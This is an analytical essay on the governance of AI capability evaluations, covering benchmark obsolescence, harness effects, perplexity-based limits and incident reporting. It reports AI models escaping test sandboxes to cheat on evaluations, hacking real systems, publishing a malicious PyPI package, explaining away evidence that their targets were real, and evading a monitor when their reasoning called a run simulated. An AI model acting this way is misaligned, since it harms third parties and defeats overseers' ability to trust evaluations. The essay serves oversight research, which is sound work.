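*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveyed the rules of the EU and 19 countries without a frontier AI developer. By 30 July 2026, the survey had found 136 provisions on evaluation and verification in 16 of the 20 jurisdictions. Only six, about 4%, were in binding law. The rest were in guidance, strategies or bills that had not passed.

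Even the binding provisions rarely apply to the companies that build the models. The survey's detailed count includes two that do, Article 55 of the EU AI Act and Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 Framework Act. But its abstract lists the EU as the only jurisdiction with a binding evaluation duty on model developers, so the Korean case is doubtful.

Most provisions require testing but don't name a benchmark, set a threshold or define failure. Ninety provisions provide for self-assessment and 30 allow for an independent third party; some do both. Human uplift testing appears only twice, in the EU Code and in the UK AI Security Institute's description of its approach. The institute has no statutory mandate and tests the models that companies choose to submit.

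Vague duties like these set few specific requirements that could become outdated, but they also guarantee little. The survey found more pressure in rules for particular buyers and industries. To win government contracts in Japan, suppliers must meet guidelines that require tests before release and after a major model update. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Australia, the main national AI instrument is advisory, and 13 of the 25 evaluation provisions come from New South Wales. State agencies there must use an assessment framework that includes a question about whether a system resists being shut down, which officials can answer even if they have no means of testing for it.

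### Where a method could harden

The open wording of these statutes gives less protection against checkbox compliance than it seems to, because agencies can add detailed requirements themselves. The paperwork that critics blamed on FISMA came largely from a White House circular, and bank supervisors made value-at-risk binding through their own rules.

In the EU, the most likely place for rules that name particular test protocols is a harmonised standard, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, providers can rely on the Code of Practice until such a standard appears. After that, the law presumes that a provider following the standard meets the duties it covers. A provider that uses a different method and has no approved code to rely on must convince the Commission that its method is adequate. If the standard named particular protocols,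 following it would usually be cheaper and safer than defending a better test.

The Commission proposed delaying the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until standards and related arrangements were ready, and the EU has since postponed the main requirements to December 2027 and August 2028. Standards bodies that have taken years to agree on a text may also be slow to revise it.

In the United States, audit criteria are more likely to play this role. Illinois auditors will need working checklists by 2028, and California's agency will have to decide which verifiers' methods are acceptable. Insurers, courts and business customers could start expecting the same checks without any new law. New York's regulator could prescribe a method in its rules, or informally tell companies which tests it finds convincing.

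## How quickly AI capability tests go out of date

If a European standard or an Illinois audit checklist named a particular test, the test might become too easy for new models before anyone revised the document. In March 2026 the best models scored under 1% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that measures general reasoning. In November one model scored 100%, although only on a set-up adapted to its developer's models. The experts who drafted the EU Code suggested reviewing the Code about every two years.

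A test can stop giving useful information in several ways:

- Models get close to the top score, so the test no longer separates a strong model from a stronger one.
- The questions end up in the text that developers train models on, and the score partly reflects memory.
- Testers find better ways to draw out a model's abilities, which shows that earlier scores were too low.
- The test never covered the ability that could cause the harm.
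- A model may recognise a test and behave differently than it would in ordinary use.

### How long tests last

MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, came out in 2020. GPT-3, the best model of the time, scored 43.9%, and random guessing would have scored 25%. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest honest score at about 93%, because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors. GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, about nine-tenths of the way from guessing to that ceiling, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. The exam could distinguish leading models for about three years, and companies later stopped reporting their scores on it.

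Newer tests have gone out of date faster. ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, also runs an annual contest on an older set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-2. The winning score in that contest rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026 (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, best model | 43.9% (2020) | 86.4% (2023) | 3 years |
| ARC-AGI-2, contest winner | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) | 1 year |
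| ARC-AGI-3, best model, standard set-up | Under 1% (March 2026) | 70.3% (November 2026) | 8 months |

Three tests are too few to give a reliable rate, and none of them measures a dangerous ability. But a test for dangerous abilities can lose its main use long before models solve it, because developers and regulators mostly want it to rule an ability out. Failure on an easy biology test is reassuring, as it is on the easy hacking test HonestCyberEval, but a model that passes half of the biology test might or might not be able to help someone build a weapon. Anthropic reached this point in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4. It released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or chemical weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so.

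Leaked questions make a high score harder to interpret. *Bench-2-CoP* cites research in which many leading models showed signs of having memorised questions from GSM8K and MATH, two sets of mathematics problems. A test's owner can keep the questions secret, but then outsiders can't look for mistakes like those in MMLU. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a leak would make a model look more dangerous than it is. A developer that gets a worrying score could blame a leak, and a regulator without access to the training data would find that claim hard to check.

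### The same model with a different score

In July 2026 OpenAI investigated why its model GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on ARC-AGI-3, although it had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the result partly to the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. One of the two settings let the model keep its earlier reasoning as it played, and the other condensed a long history so that the model could keep using it. In one game, Sol finished all six levels with OpenAI's harness, while no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first.

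The gap between standard and adapted harnesses remained as models improved. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, scored 62.7% with the standard harness. The same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's own harness, according to Constantin (2026) in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard harness and 100% with the adapted one.

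A standard harness lets people compare models on equal terms, while an adapted one gives a better idea of the most a model can do. Regulating dangerous abilities requires scores from an adapted harness, because a determined attacker will also look for better settings. If a standard fixed the harness to make results comparable, its scores would go on understating what models can do as outside users found better harnesses.

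OpenAI also had a commercial reason to look for the missing settings, because a higher ARC-AGI-3 score makes its product look better. A developer whose model scores badly on a bioweapons test has no commercial reason to check for a similar problem.

The number of attempts matters as well. Suppose a model solves a hacking task on 10% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it succeeds at least once is then:

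| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 12 | 72% |
| 50 | 99.5% |

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had published about elicitation for their leading models. OpenAI reported giving GPT-5 twelve attempts at some hacking challenges. Google DeepMind reported between 10 and 50 attempts in its cybersecurity tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Anthropic described using tools, revised prompts and versions of its model trained without the usual refusals. The institute found no mention of elicitation methods for models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Those five companies may have done more than they published, but outsiders cannot tell how much effort they put into elicitation when a model scores low.

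One remedy is to report how results vary with elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) gives separate forecasts for low and high elicitation on three tests, including a hacking test called Cybench. A regulator that saw both figures would know how much a model's result depended on that effort.

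### Abilities that the common tests missed

*Bench-2-CoP* compared widely used tests with the EU Code's list of abilities and tendencies that can create systemic risk. The researchers reviewed the technical reports of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google and found 23 tests in common use. They excluded those that measured only technical skill, such as coding or mathematics, and kept five that might reveal something about the Code's risks. They added a newer test, Humanity's Last Exam, to see whether expert-written questions did better.

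| Test | What it covers | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Knowledge in 57 subjects | 115,700 |
| BBQ | Social bias | 58,492 |
| CommonsenseQA | Everyday reasoning | 10,962 |
| Big Bench Hard | Varied difficult tasks | 6,511 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 2,500 |
| TruthfulQA | Common falsehoods | 790 |

A language model then sorted the questions into the Code's categories, and human experts checked its work by labelling a sample of 597 questions, with at least 30 from each test. On average, 61.6% of a test's relevant questions concerned the tendency to make things up, and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. The questions did not test some loss-of-control abilities, including evading human oversight, self-replication and automated AI development. BBQ supplied nearly all the questions on bias, so any flaw in how it represents bias would affect nearly all the evidence on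 that risk.

The choice of tests explains part of this result. A multiple-choice exam can hardly show whether a model could copy itself to another computer, and none of the six tests requires a model to carry out a long task. The researchers' list also included SecureBio's biosecurity tests, which OpenAI and Anthropic used, but the final six left them out. The Future of Life Institute's comparison mentions tests of AI research skills at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so developers were already examining at least one of the abilities that *Bench-2-CoP* found missing from the six tests.

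The study is better evidence about what a regulator would get by adopting the best-known public tests. MMLU makes up 59% of the study's questions, and companies have stopped reporting MMLU scores. A standard built on these tests would be partly out of date when it took effect, and updating the questions would not fill the gap on loss of control.

### Scores that were unreliable from the start

Tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of answering questions, come closer to the risks that worry lawmakers, but they are harder to score. *Measurement Without Validity* divides the possible errors into badly designed tasks, unrealistic simulated users and faulty grading, and argues that these errors multiply. If a test loses 30% of its valid information through its tasks, 20% through simulation and 25% through grading, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%.

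The paper presents this as a conceptual limit, not a proved theorem, and illustrates it with invented percentages. Nobody has measured the grading error for any of the five test configurations the paper examined. The paper does cite real faults of the other two kinds. In a review of ten popular agent tests, seven had flawed tasks, and agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks in one of the tests. In another study, an agent's success rate varied by up to nine percentage points depending on which language model played the customer.

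Suppose a company's published framework treats a score of 50% as a warning. The same model might score 46% with one simulated customer and 55% with another, and the company could honestly report either figure. The choice of simulated customer could therefore decide whether the company has to act.

The paper also surveys 55 publications on evaluating agents, 26 of which report no measure of how much graders agreed beyond chance. Such a measure matters because two graders who each pass 90% of attempts at random will still agree 82% of the time. The paper recommends a score of at least 0.80 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, before a test is used for regulatory reporting.

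The survey covers papers chosen to illustrate the main kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. Some of the omissions are also harmless. A program that checks whether an agent has retrieved a hidden file gives the same answer every time and needs no second grader, though someone still has to check that the program looks for the right thing.

### Compute and perplexity as yardsticks

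General measures of how advanced a model is can also go out of date, though regulators might prefer them because individual tests age so quickly. California's SB 53, for example, uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations. In December 2026, less than a year after the law took effect, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year took fewer operations than that, including some that pushed the frontier forward (Faisal 2026, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*). Better algorithms had made each operation more effective, so a fixed threshold can miss some of the strongest models, depending on how the state counts operations.

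Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next piece of text, and perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options it is choosing between. If it always gives the correct piece a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, which they call loss. Lower is better for both.

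In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a way to compare developers and inform shared safety standards. He suggested that companies commit to common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they could better understand and monitor AI behaviour. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman supported limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they called perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ".

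Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, can keep improving long after the model has answered every exam question correctly, although nobody knows how low it can go. Lorica (2026) writes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that loss, from which perplexity is calculated, has held up well as a measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

Testing successive models on the same data can reveal sudden changes in how fast they improve. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. OpenAI had tested 13 of its models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. Their loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. The sample was small, and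 the philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the abrupt change was a measurement artefact.

The same figures show a serious weakness. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), there was little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Much of the progress in those years came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for solving problems, and OpenAI measured perplexity before that stage.

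Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own and called loss an excellent research tool, but found three drawbacks in using it to set limits. He illustrated the first by comparing OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests.

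| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, the more capable model. Kaplan concluded that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A safety limit needs an upper bound because it is meant to ensure that a model cannot do more than people are ready for.

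According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, his second objection was that a company could make its loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example: a model that never produces the letter Z gives it a probability of zero, so its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite, yet it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would easily spot that trick, but other cases are less clear, since a company might change how it trains a model for good technical reasons and get a worse figure as a side effect.

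Kaplan's third objection was that limiting only the first stage of training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov roughly estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best downloadable models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%). If that held for the leading companies, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that it would carry over neatly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into the other stages.

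Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity misses advances outside the first stage and is hard to compare between companies, and he never proposed using it alone. The two chief scientists therefore disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Kaplan wants companies to track loss together with general capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. But if a general capability score is built from many tests, those tests have to be replaced as models solve them, and measuring whether a model can evade its monitors requires the kind of test that *Bench-2-CoP* could not find.

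Larsen and his colleagues still favour even an imperfect perplexity limit. They think companies could amend it as people found ways around it, and that the benefit of having any shared limit would probably outweigh the risk of crowding out better ones. But someone would need the authority to amend it. Pachocki did not say who would judge compliance, and Altman and Brockman left open where the first limit should be, who would check it and what would happen to a company that crossed it.

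## Loss data: what exposed the older methods and what AI evaluations lack

People with the authority to replace a test or change a limit first have to find out that it has failed. For some of the older methods, the evidence of failure came from loss data, which are records of actual harm or loss that show whether a protective method worked. For others, it came from inspections, experiments or mathematics.

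| Method | What exposed its weakness | Why outsiders could see it |
|---|---|---|
| Value-at-risk (VaR) | Daily trading losses larger than the models allowed for | Banks had to record both figures, and supervisors could collect them |
| PCI DSS | Thefts from companies that had recently passed | State laws made companies announce thefts |
| FISMA reviews | Reports by inspectors general and GAO | The law required yearly evaluations, and GAO published results |
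| FIPS 140 certificates | Flaws in certified versions of software | Flaws and certificates both appear on public lists |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | Mathematical analysis | NIST published the algorithm in full |
| 90-day password changes | An experiment on 7,752 university accounts | Researchers obtained the old passwords |

### How breach notification made a public record

Companies usually prefer not to disclose that they have lost customers' data, and until 2003 most American companies could legally keep quiet. California passed the first state breach notification law in 2002, effective July 2003. It required companies to tell Californians when someone had taken, or probably had taken, their unencrypted personal information. In February 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that fraudsters had obtained their records. After an outcry in other states, it notified about 110,000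 more people. Other legislatures copied the law, and by 2018 every state had one.

Letters sent to thousands of customers under these laws soon reached the press, and people began collecting the announcements in databases. This allowed the Star Tribune to match Trustwave's clients against known breaches, even though the laws were not about PCI DSS.

A company had to send breach notification letters once customer data had been taken, whether or not any customer had lost money, and it did not have to admit fault. Because the letters went to the people affected, officials could not keep a breach private. But the letters did not have to name the assessor that had certified the company, and compliance records stayed private, so nobody could tell from the letters whether certification made a breach less likely. The card industry could still say that no breached company had been fully compliant.

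### Ten releases a year

The banks' records were better than this because they paired a prediction with an outcome every trading day. If losses exceed a 99% VaR model's figure on 3% of days instead of 1%, a year of 250 trading days has about 7.5 such exceptions on average, and the Basel backtest flags the model about 87% of the time.

A capability evaluation also makes a prediction, for example that a model cannot help an amateur build a biological weapon. Suppose a set of tests should wrongly clear no more than 1% of models but actually wrongly clears 3%. If companies release ten major models a year, collecting 250 trials takes 25 years. In a single year, the chance of at least one wrong clearance is 26% at the 3% rate and 10% at the 1% rate. One wrong clearance would therefore be weak evidence that the tests had the higher error rate. Waiting for more trials doesn't help much, because developers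 will have replaced the tests many times in 25 years and the trials will not all be of the same method.

### Why a wrong result may leave no trace

The 25-year figure assumes that somebody notices every mistake. A bank knows its trading result by the evening, but an ability that an evaluation missed comes to light only if someone with bad intentions finds and uses it, and investigators then trace the harm back to the model. Suppose, for illustration, that this happens with 5% of wrongly cleared models. The chance that it happens with none of ten such models is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%.

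The harms are also much more severe. A bank can survive five days of excessive losses in a year, and under the Basel rule regulators use those days to judge its risk model. Regulators cannot wait for repeated catastrophes of the size that California's SB 53 covers before changing an AI evaluation.

Safeguards also hide mistakes in evaluations. Developers often test a model without its usual protections to find out what it can do, then release it with filters that block dangerous requests. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards as a precaution. If nobody ever builds a weapon with it, the filters may have worked, or the model may never have been able to help.

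Developers hold the remaining evidence, including the full transcripts of their tests, users' requests and records of what the filters blocked. Outsiders mostly see summaries. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a developer redact the documents it has to publish to protect trade secrets, its own cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted text for five years.

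### The break-ins of 2026

In the summer of 2026, tests of AI models themselves caused harm, and the developers' accounts gave outsiders an unusually close look at how such tests work. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to escape from an isolated test environment, and had then got into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. The models were reportedly looking for information that would let them cheat on an internal evaluation (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). If they had cheated without anyone noticing, the test score would have been worthless.

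Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests and found three incidents, which it described nine days later in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The models had to fetch a hidden piece of information from a practice machine, and the prompt told them they had no internet access. They did have it, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the tests.

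One model attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Another, Claude Mythos 5, published a booby-trapped program on PyPI, the public library of Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. A third scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The models used simple techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, so the incidents do not show that Anthropic had underestimated their hacking skills. They do expose several weaknesses in the tests:

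- **The conditions were wrong for months.** Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew about the open connection until July, although the earliest break-in dated from January. The models had a tool that the people interpreting the scores thought they lacked.
- **The score could miss what the model did.** An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable. It tried eight times to abandon the task, but a fault in the software prevented it from stopping. It then broke into a stranger's machine and gained control of it. A test that counts only hidden items found would record this run as a failure.
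- **One good outcome was partly luck.** The model that had scanned 9,000 targets stopped when it recognised that its victim was real, and Anthropic took some comfort from that in July. When researchers later reran the model many times from the same point, it stopped in only about 5.5% of attempts.

The last two findings come from a longer analysis that Anthropic published in September. Before release, the company had also tested how its models tend to behave, as distinct from what they can do, but these tests gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. None of them included a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the environment was real.

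Anthropic has since built such a test. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action 82% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33% of runs. The newer models did harm only when they described their surroundings as fake in their written reasoning, which was correct because the runs were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about applying the results to the real world.

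The search for the incidents shows how hard it is to collect such evidence, even with every record available. The first review missed a batch of transcripts that contained the January break-in. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. One of its monitoring systems would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. It flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the model's explanation that everything was simulated, and about 50% when researchers removed that explanation.

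An outside auditor would have been less likely to find the incidents. The first three involved six runs out of 141,006, so an auditor who read 500 transcripts at random would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any of the six. The victims did not expose the incidents either, since the two organisations that Anthropic could reach in July had not noticed the intrusion.

Anthropic also changed its mind about what had gone wrong. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. By September it thought the models had been reckless and had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a less flattering second account, but the change is a reason not to rely on a developer's first reading of its own records. Anthropic has given METR, the outside evaluator, access to the transcripts and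 its staff for an independent investigation.

These break-ins caused limited damage and revealed a great deal, so they resemble what safety engineers call near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Near misses are the most promising replacement for loss data because they happen more often than disasters. But outsiders learned of these break-ins only because OpenAI published its account and Anthropic then looked for more.

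### Incident reports

California's law was meant to bring such events to light. Under SB 53, developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law counts four kinds of event:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, and death or injury results.
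- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour don't count.

The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, and California said it did not meet the reporting threshold in the state's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar incidents within days, and none of them triggered the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

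California's breach law requires disclosure once someone has taken the data, while SB 53 mostly requires it once someone is hurt. A breach law written like SB 53 probably would not have required Heartland to disclose the theft of nearly 130 million card records, because the theft injured nobody.

Even with a wider definition, the tests would be hard to check against incidents. The reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, but not what the developer's tests had found beforehand. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly summary, but the information will be anonymised and aggregated, so readers won't be able to match an incident to the published test results of the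 model involved. Confidentiality may encourage companies to report more frankly, and the office can pass reports to other authorities, but only officials could make the comparison.

The EU's Code of Practice goes further, requiring signatories to report serious incidents to the AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. The deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches is five days, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could count as one even if nobody was hurt. The reports must also analyse the causes, including any failure of safeguards, and describe related patterns, such as data on near misses. A regulator could use them to learn whether an evaluation had missed something. But these reports are not public either, so outside researchers cannot use them as the Federal Reserve's economists used the banks' trading results.

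California is now reconsidering its rules. In August 2026 OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked the state to make developers monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another company's security. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the request might also hinder competitors. In November a state report recommended expanded incident reporting, and the governor's office cited dozens of recent escapes from test environments in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). That month the state's attorney general sued OpenAI, claiming that a lack of safeguards had led to the Hugging Face hack, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026). The lawsuit may slowly reveal records that the reporting law did not cover, but only for one incident.

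The AI Incident Database counts incidents rather than losses. It recorded 362 in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*. The total mixes unintended outputs, misuse and operational failures, and many more people used AI in the second year. The 55% rise could mean that systems became more dangerous, more systems were in use, or journalists paid more attention.

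### The evidence dilemma

The July incidents bear on a wider problem that Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, call the evidence dilemma. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench ineffective policies, while late ones leave people exposed to serious risks. Their report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace presents SB 53 as a way to ease the dilemma, because the evidence that developers disclose under it, and that officials can check, can inform later laws. (Some of the contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives incident reports.)

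The plan is sensible, but the law missed the most informative incidents in its first year. The Carnegie report concludes that California needs to make sure enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. But Inside Global Tech, a law firm's blog, noted in its summary of an earlier state-commissioned report (2025) that it is hard to define an "adverse event" clearly and to give officials enough resources to follow up the reports. If a law required a report every time a model did something odd in a test, a small office might never find the important cases.

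Mandating early and waiting both have greater drawbacks for test methods than for most rules. The Basel Committee adopted VaR only a few years after banks began using it, but banks kept producing daily results, and by 2014 researchers could show exactly how the models had failed. A legislature that wrote an AI test into law today would get no comparable data, so a bad test could survive longer. Waiting is also harder to justify than usual, because the extra years would produce little evidence without new ways of recording outcomes. A duty to record and report incidents avoids much of this problem, since it can begin early without tying anyone to a test.

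### Retests and real use

Developers could also produce evidence without waiting for an attack. A year after a model's release, testers could rerun the original tests with the best tools and prompts then available. If the model solved 10% of a set of hacking tasks the first time and 45% the second, the original testers missed most of its ability. OpenAI did something similar when it changed two settings and tripled its score on ARC-AGI-3.

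Retests would also ease the shortage of trials. Testing ten models a year on 25 tasks each would give 250 comparisons, as many as a bank gets from a year of trading. The comparisons would not be independent, because one missing tool can lower a model's results on many tasks at once. Retests also can't reveal a dangerous ability that the original tasks never covered. And they need the old model, so if a developer deletes or withdraws it, nobody can retest it to check the developer's earlier claims.

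Another check is to compare test results with what people later do with the model. In November 2025 Anthropic announced that it had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI, as Smith (2025) reported for Fortune. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes further cases from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including cyber operations and biological misuse. A developer could compare each case with its tests of the same model and note where a user got further than the tests suggested was possible.

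Such a comparison can show that a test was too reassuring, but it can't confirm that a test was right, because a developer sees only the misuse it detects. The most skilled attackers are probably the best at avoiding detection. If people run a downloadable model on their own computers, its developer has no records of that use.

### Methods that failed without any losses

Researchers discredited some of the older methods before anyone could point to a victim. Shumow and Ferguson used a short piece of mathematics to expose the possible back door in Dual_EC_DRBG, years before an intruder exploited the generator in Juniper's firewalls. Zhang and colleagues cast doubt on password expiry without evidence from stolen accounts, and Stevens and colleagues found their 148 problems by reading the standards.

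Faults in AI tests can also be found before anyone is harmed. Reviewers found wrong answers in MMLU, and airline-booking tasks that an agent could pass by doing nothing, without waiting for an accident. The fact that nobody has been hurt yet therefore does not excuse a regulator for keeping a test with known faults.

It is less certain that analysis alone will persuade the people responsible for a rule. Dual_EC_DRBG and VaR both outlasted published objections by years, until the Snowden leaks forced a change to the first and banks' losses forced a change to the second. But NIST turned against password expiry because of research, without a disaster forcing it to.

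Analysis is also better at finding a fault in a test than at confirming a reassuring result. A tester who gets a supposedly harmless model to complete a dangerous task even once has disproved the earlier finding, but if a hundred attempts fail, someone with better tools might still succeed. If the model can't be downloaded, the tester also needs the developer's permission to try, whereas Shumow and Ferguson needed only a copy of the standard.

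## What the cases share, where they differ, and which warning signs apply to AI

The five older cases became well known because something went wrong, and rules that officials updated in time attract little research, so these cases can't show how often a mandate keeps a bad method in place. They do show how a method can stay in use despite evidence against it, and roughly for how long. For PCI DSS and FISMA, the table covers the requirement with the best evidence.

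| Method | Mandated | Credibly faulted | Rule changed | What ended it | What it displaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VaR for trading capital | 1996 | 1997 to 2001 | 2009 (stressed VaR added), 2016 (replacement agreed) | The losses of 2007 and 2008, though EU, UK and US banks still used it at the end of 2025 | Nothing shown |
| 90-day password changes (PCI DSS) | Before 2010 | 2010 | 2022 | Research and multi-factor logins, though it survives for some password-only accounts | Possibly longer passwords |
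| Three-year security reviews (FISMA) | 2003, for every system | By 2010 | 2016 | A new law that made the White House budget office rewrite its circular | Some of the State Department's security staff time |
| Certificates tied to one version (FIPS 140) | 1995 | By 2022 | 2025, for cloud services | Still in force | Patched versions of certified software |
| Dual_EC_DRBG | 2006, as one of four approved generators | 2006 to 2007 | 2013 (warning), 2015 (removal) | The Snowden leaks | Nothing shown |

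The rules for VaR and password expiry first changed about twelve years after serious criticism began. The gap was about six years for FISMA reviews and Dual_EC_DRBG, and about three for FIPS 140, counting from NIST's notice of its backlog. These figures are rough because people can disagree about when a criticism became credible, but the gaps are long compared with the useful life of an AI test. The MMLU exam distinguished the leading models for about three years. If a law had adopted it in 2020 and officials had dropped it six years after it stopped being useful, it would have been out of date for six of its nine years in force.

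### Which of the three claims hold

In all five cases, people in the field knew about the weakness while the method was in force. The evidence that the mandate kept the method in place varies much more. It is strongest for password expiry, because merchants that knew better still had to comply, and for FIPS 140, because vendors' behaviour changed soon after the policy did. It is fairly strong for FISMA, because the State Department had to keep producing documents after it had built something more useful. It is weaker for VaR, which banks chose before regulators did, and for Dual_EC_DRBG, which no vendor had to use to get a FIPS 140 certificate.

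The evidence is weakest for crowding out, where a mandate draws people away from other security work. The only documented example is the State Department's first round of certification, when the department borrowed staff from the bureau that watches for intruders. Even there, nobody recorded what those people would otherwise have done.

FIPS 140 clearly displaced something better, but in a different way, since money and staff had little to do with it. Until 2025, cloud providers had little room to patch a certified module because the patched version did not count under the rule.

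Elsewhere, crowding out is only asserted or inferred. Alan Paller told Congress that agencies had put off security investments to buy reports, but he gave no figures for the lost investments. Retailers argued that PCI DSS spending should have gone towards storing less card data, without showing that it would have. Forced password changes probably made people less willing to memorise a long passphrase, but the 2010 study didn't test this. In banking, the evidence is against crowding out, because many banks ran a second model for their own use. There is no case for crowding out with Dual_EC_DRBG.

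The risk that mandated AI tests will crowd out better ones is therefore plausible but has little precedent. There is better support for the FIPS 140 problem, in which a developer could build a better test but the regulator would accept only the old one.

### Five ways for a method to fail

VaR did not measure the size of rare, large losses. A test that reports an average success rate for an AI model has a similar weakness, because a handful of dangerous runs among thousands would barely change the average.

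Password expiry made sense when organisations adopted it, but later research undermined the case for it. The closest AI equivalent is a fixed test set-up. For example, a standard that fixed the settings first used to test OpenAI's model on ARC-AGI-3 would have kept the model's score at a third of what it later reached.

Under FISMA, agencies wrote documents describing how their systems were protected, and officials counted the documents. The same could happen with AI developers' published safety frameworks, particularly if auditors check only that a company did what its framework promised.

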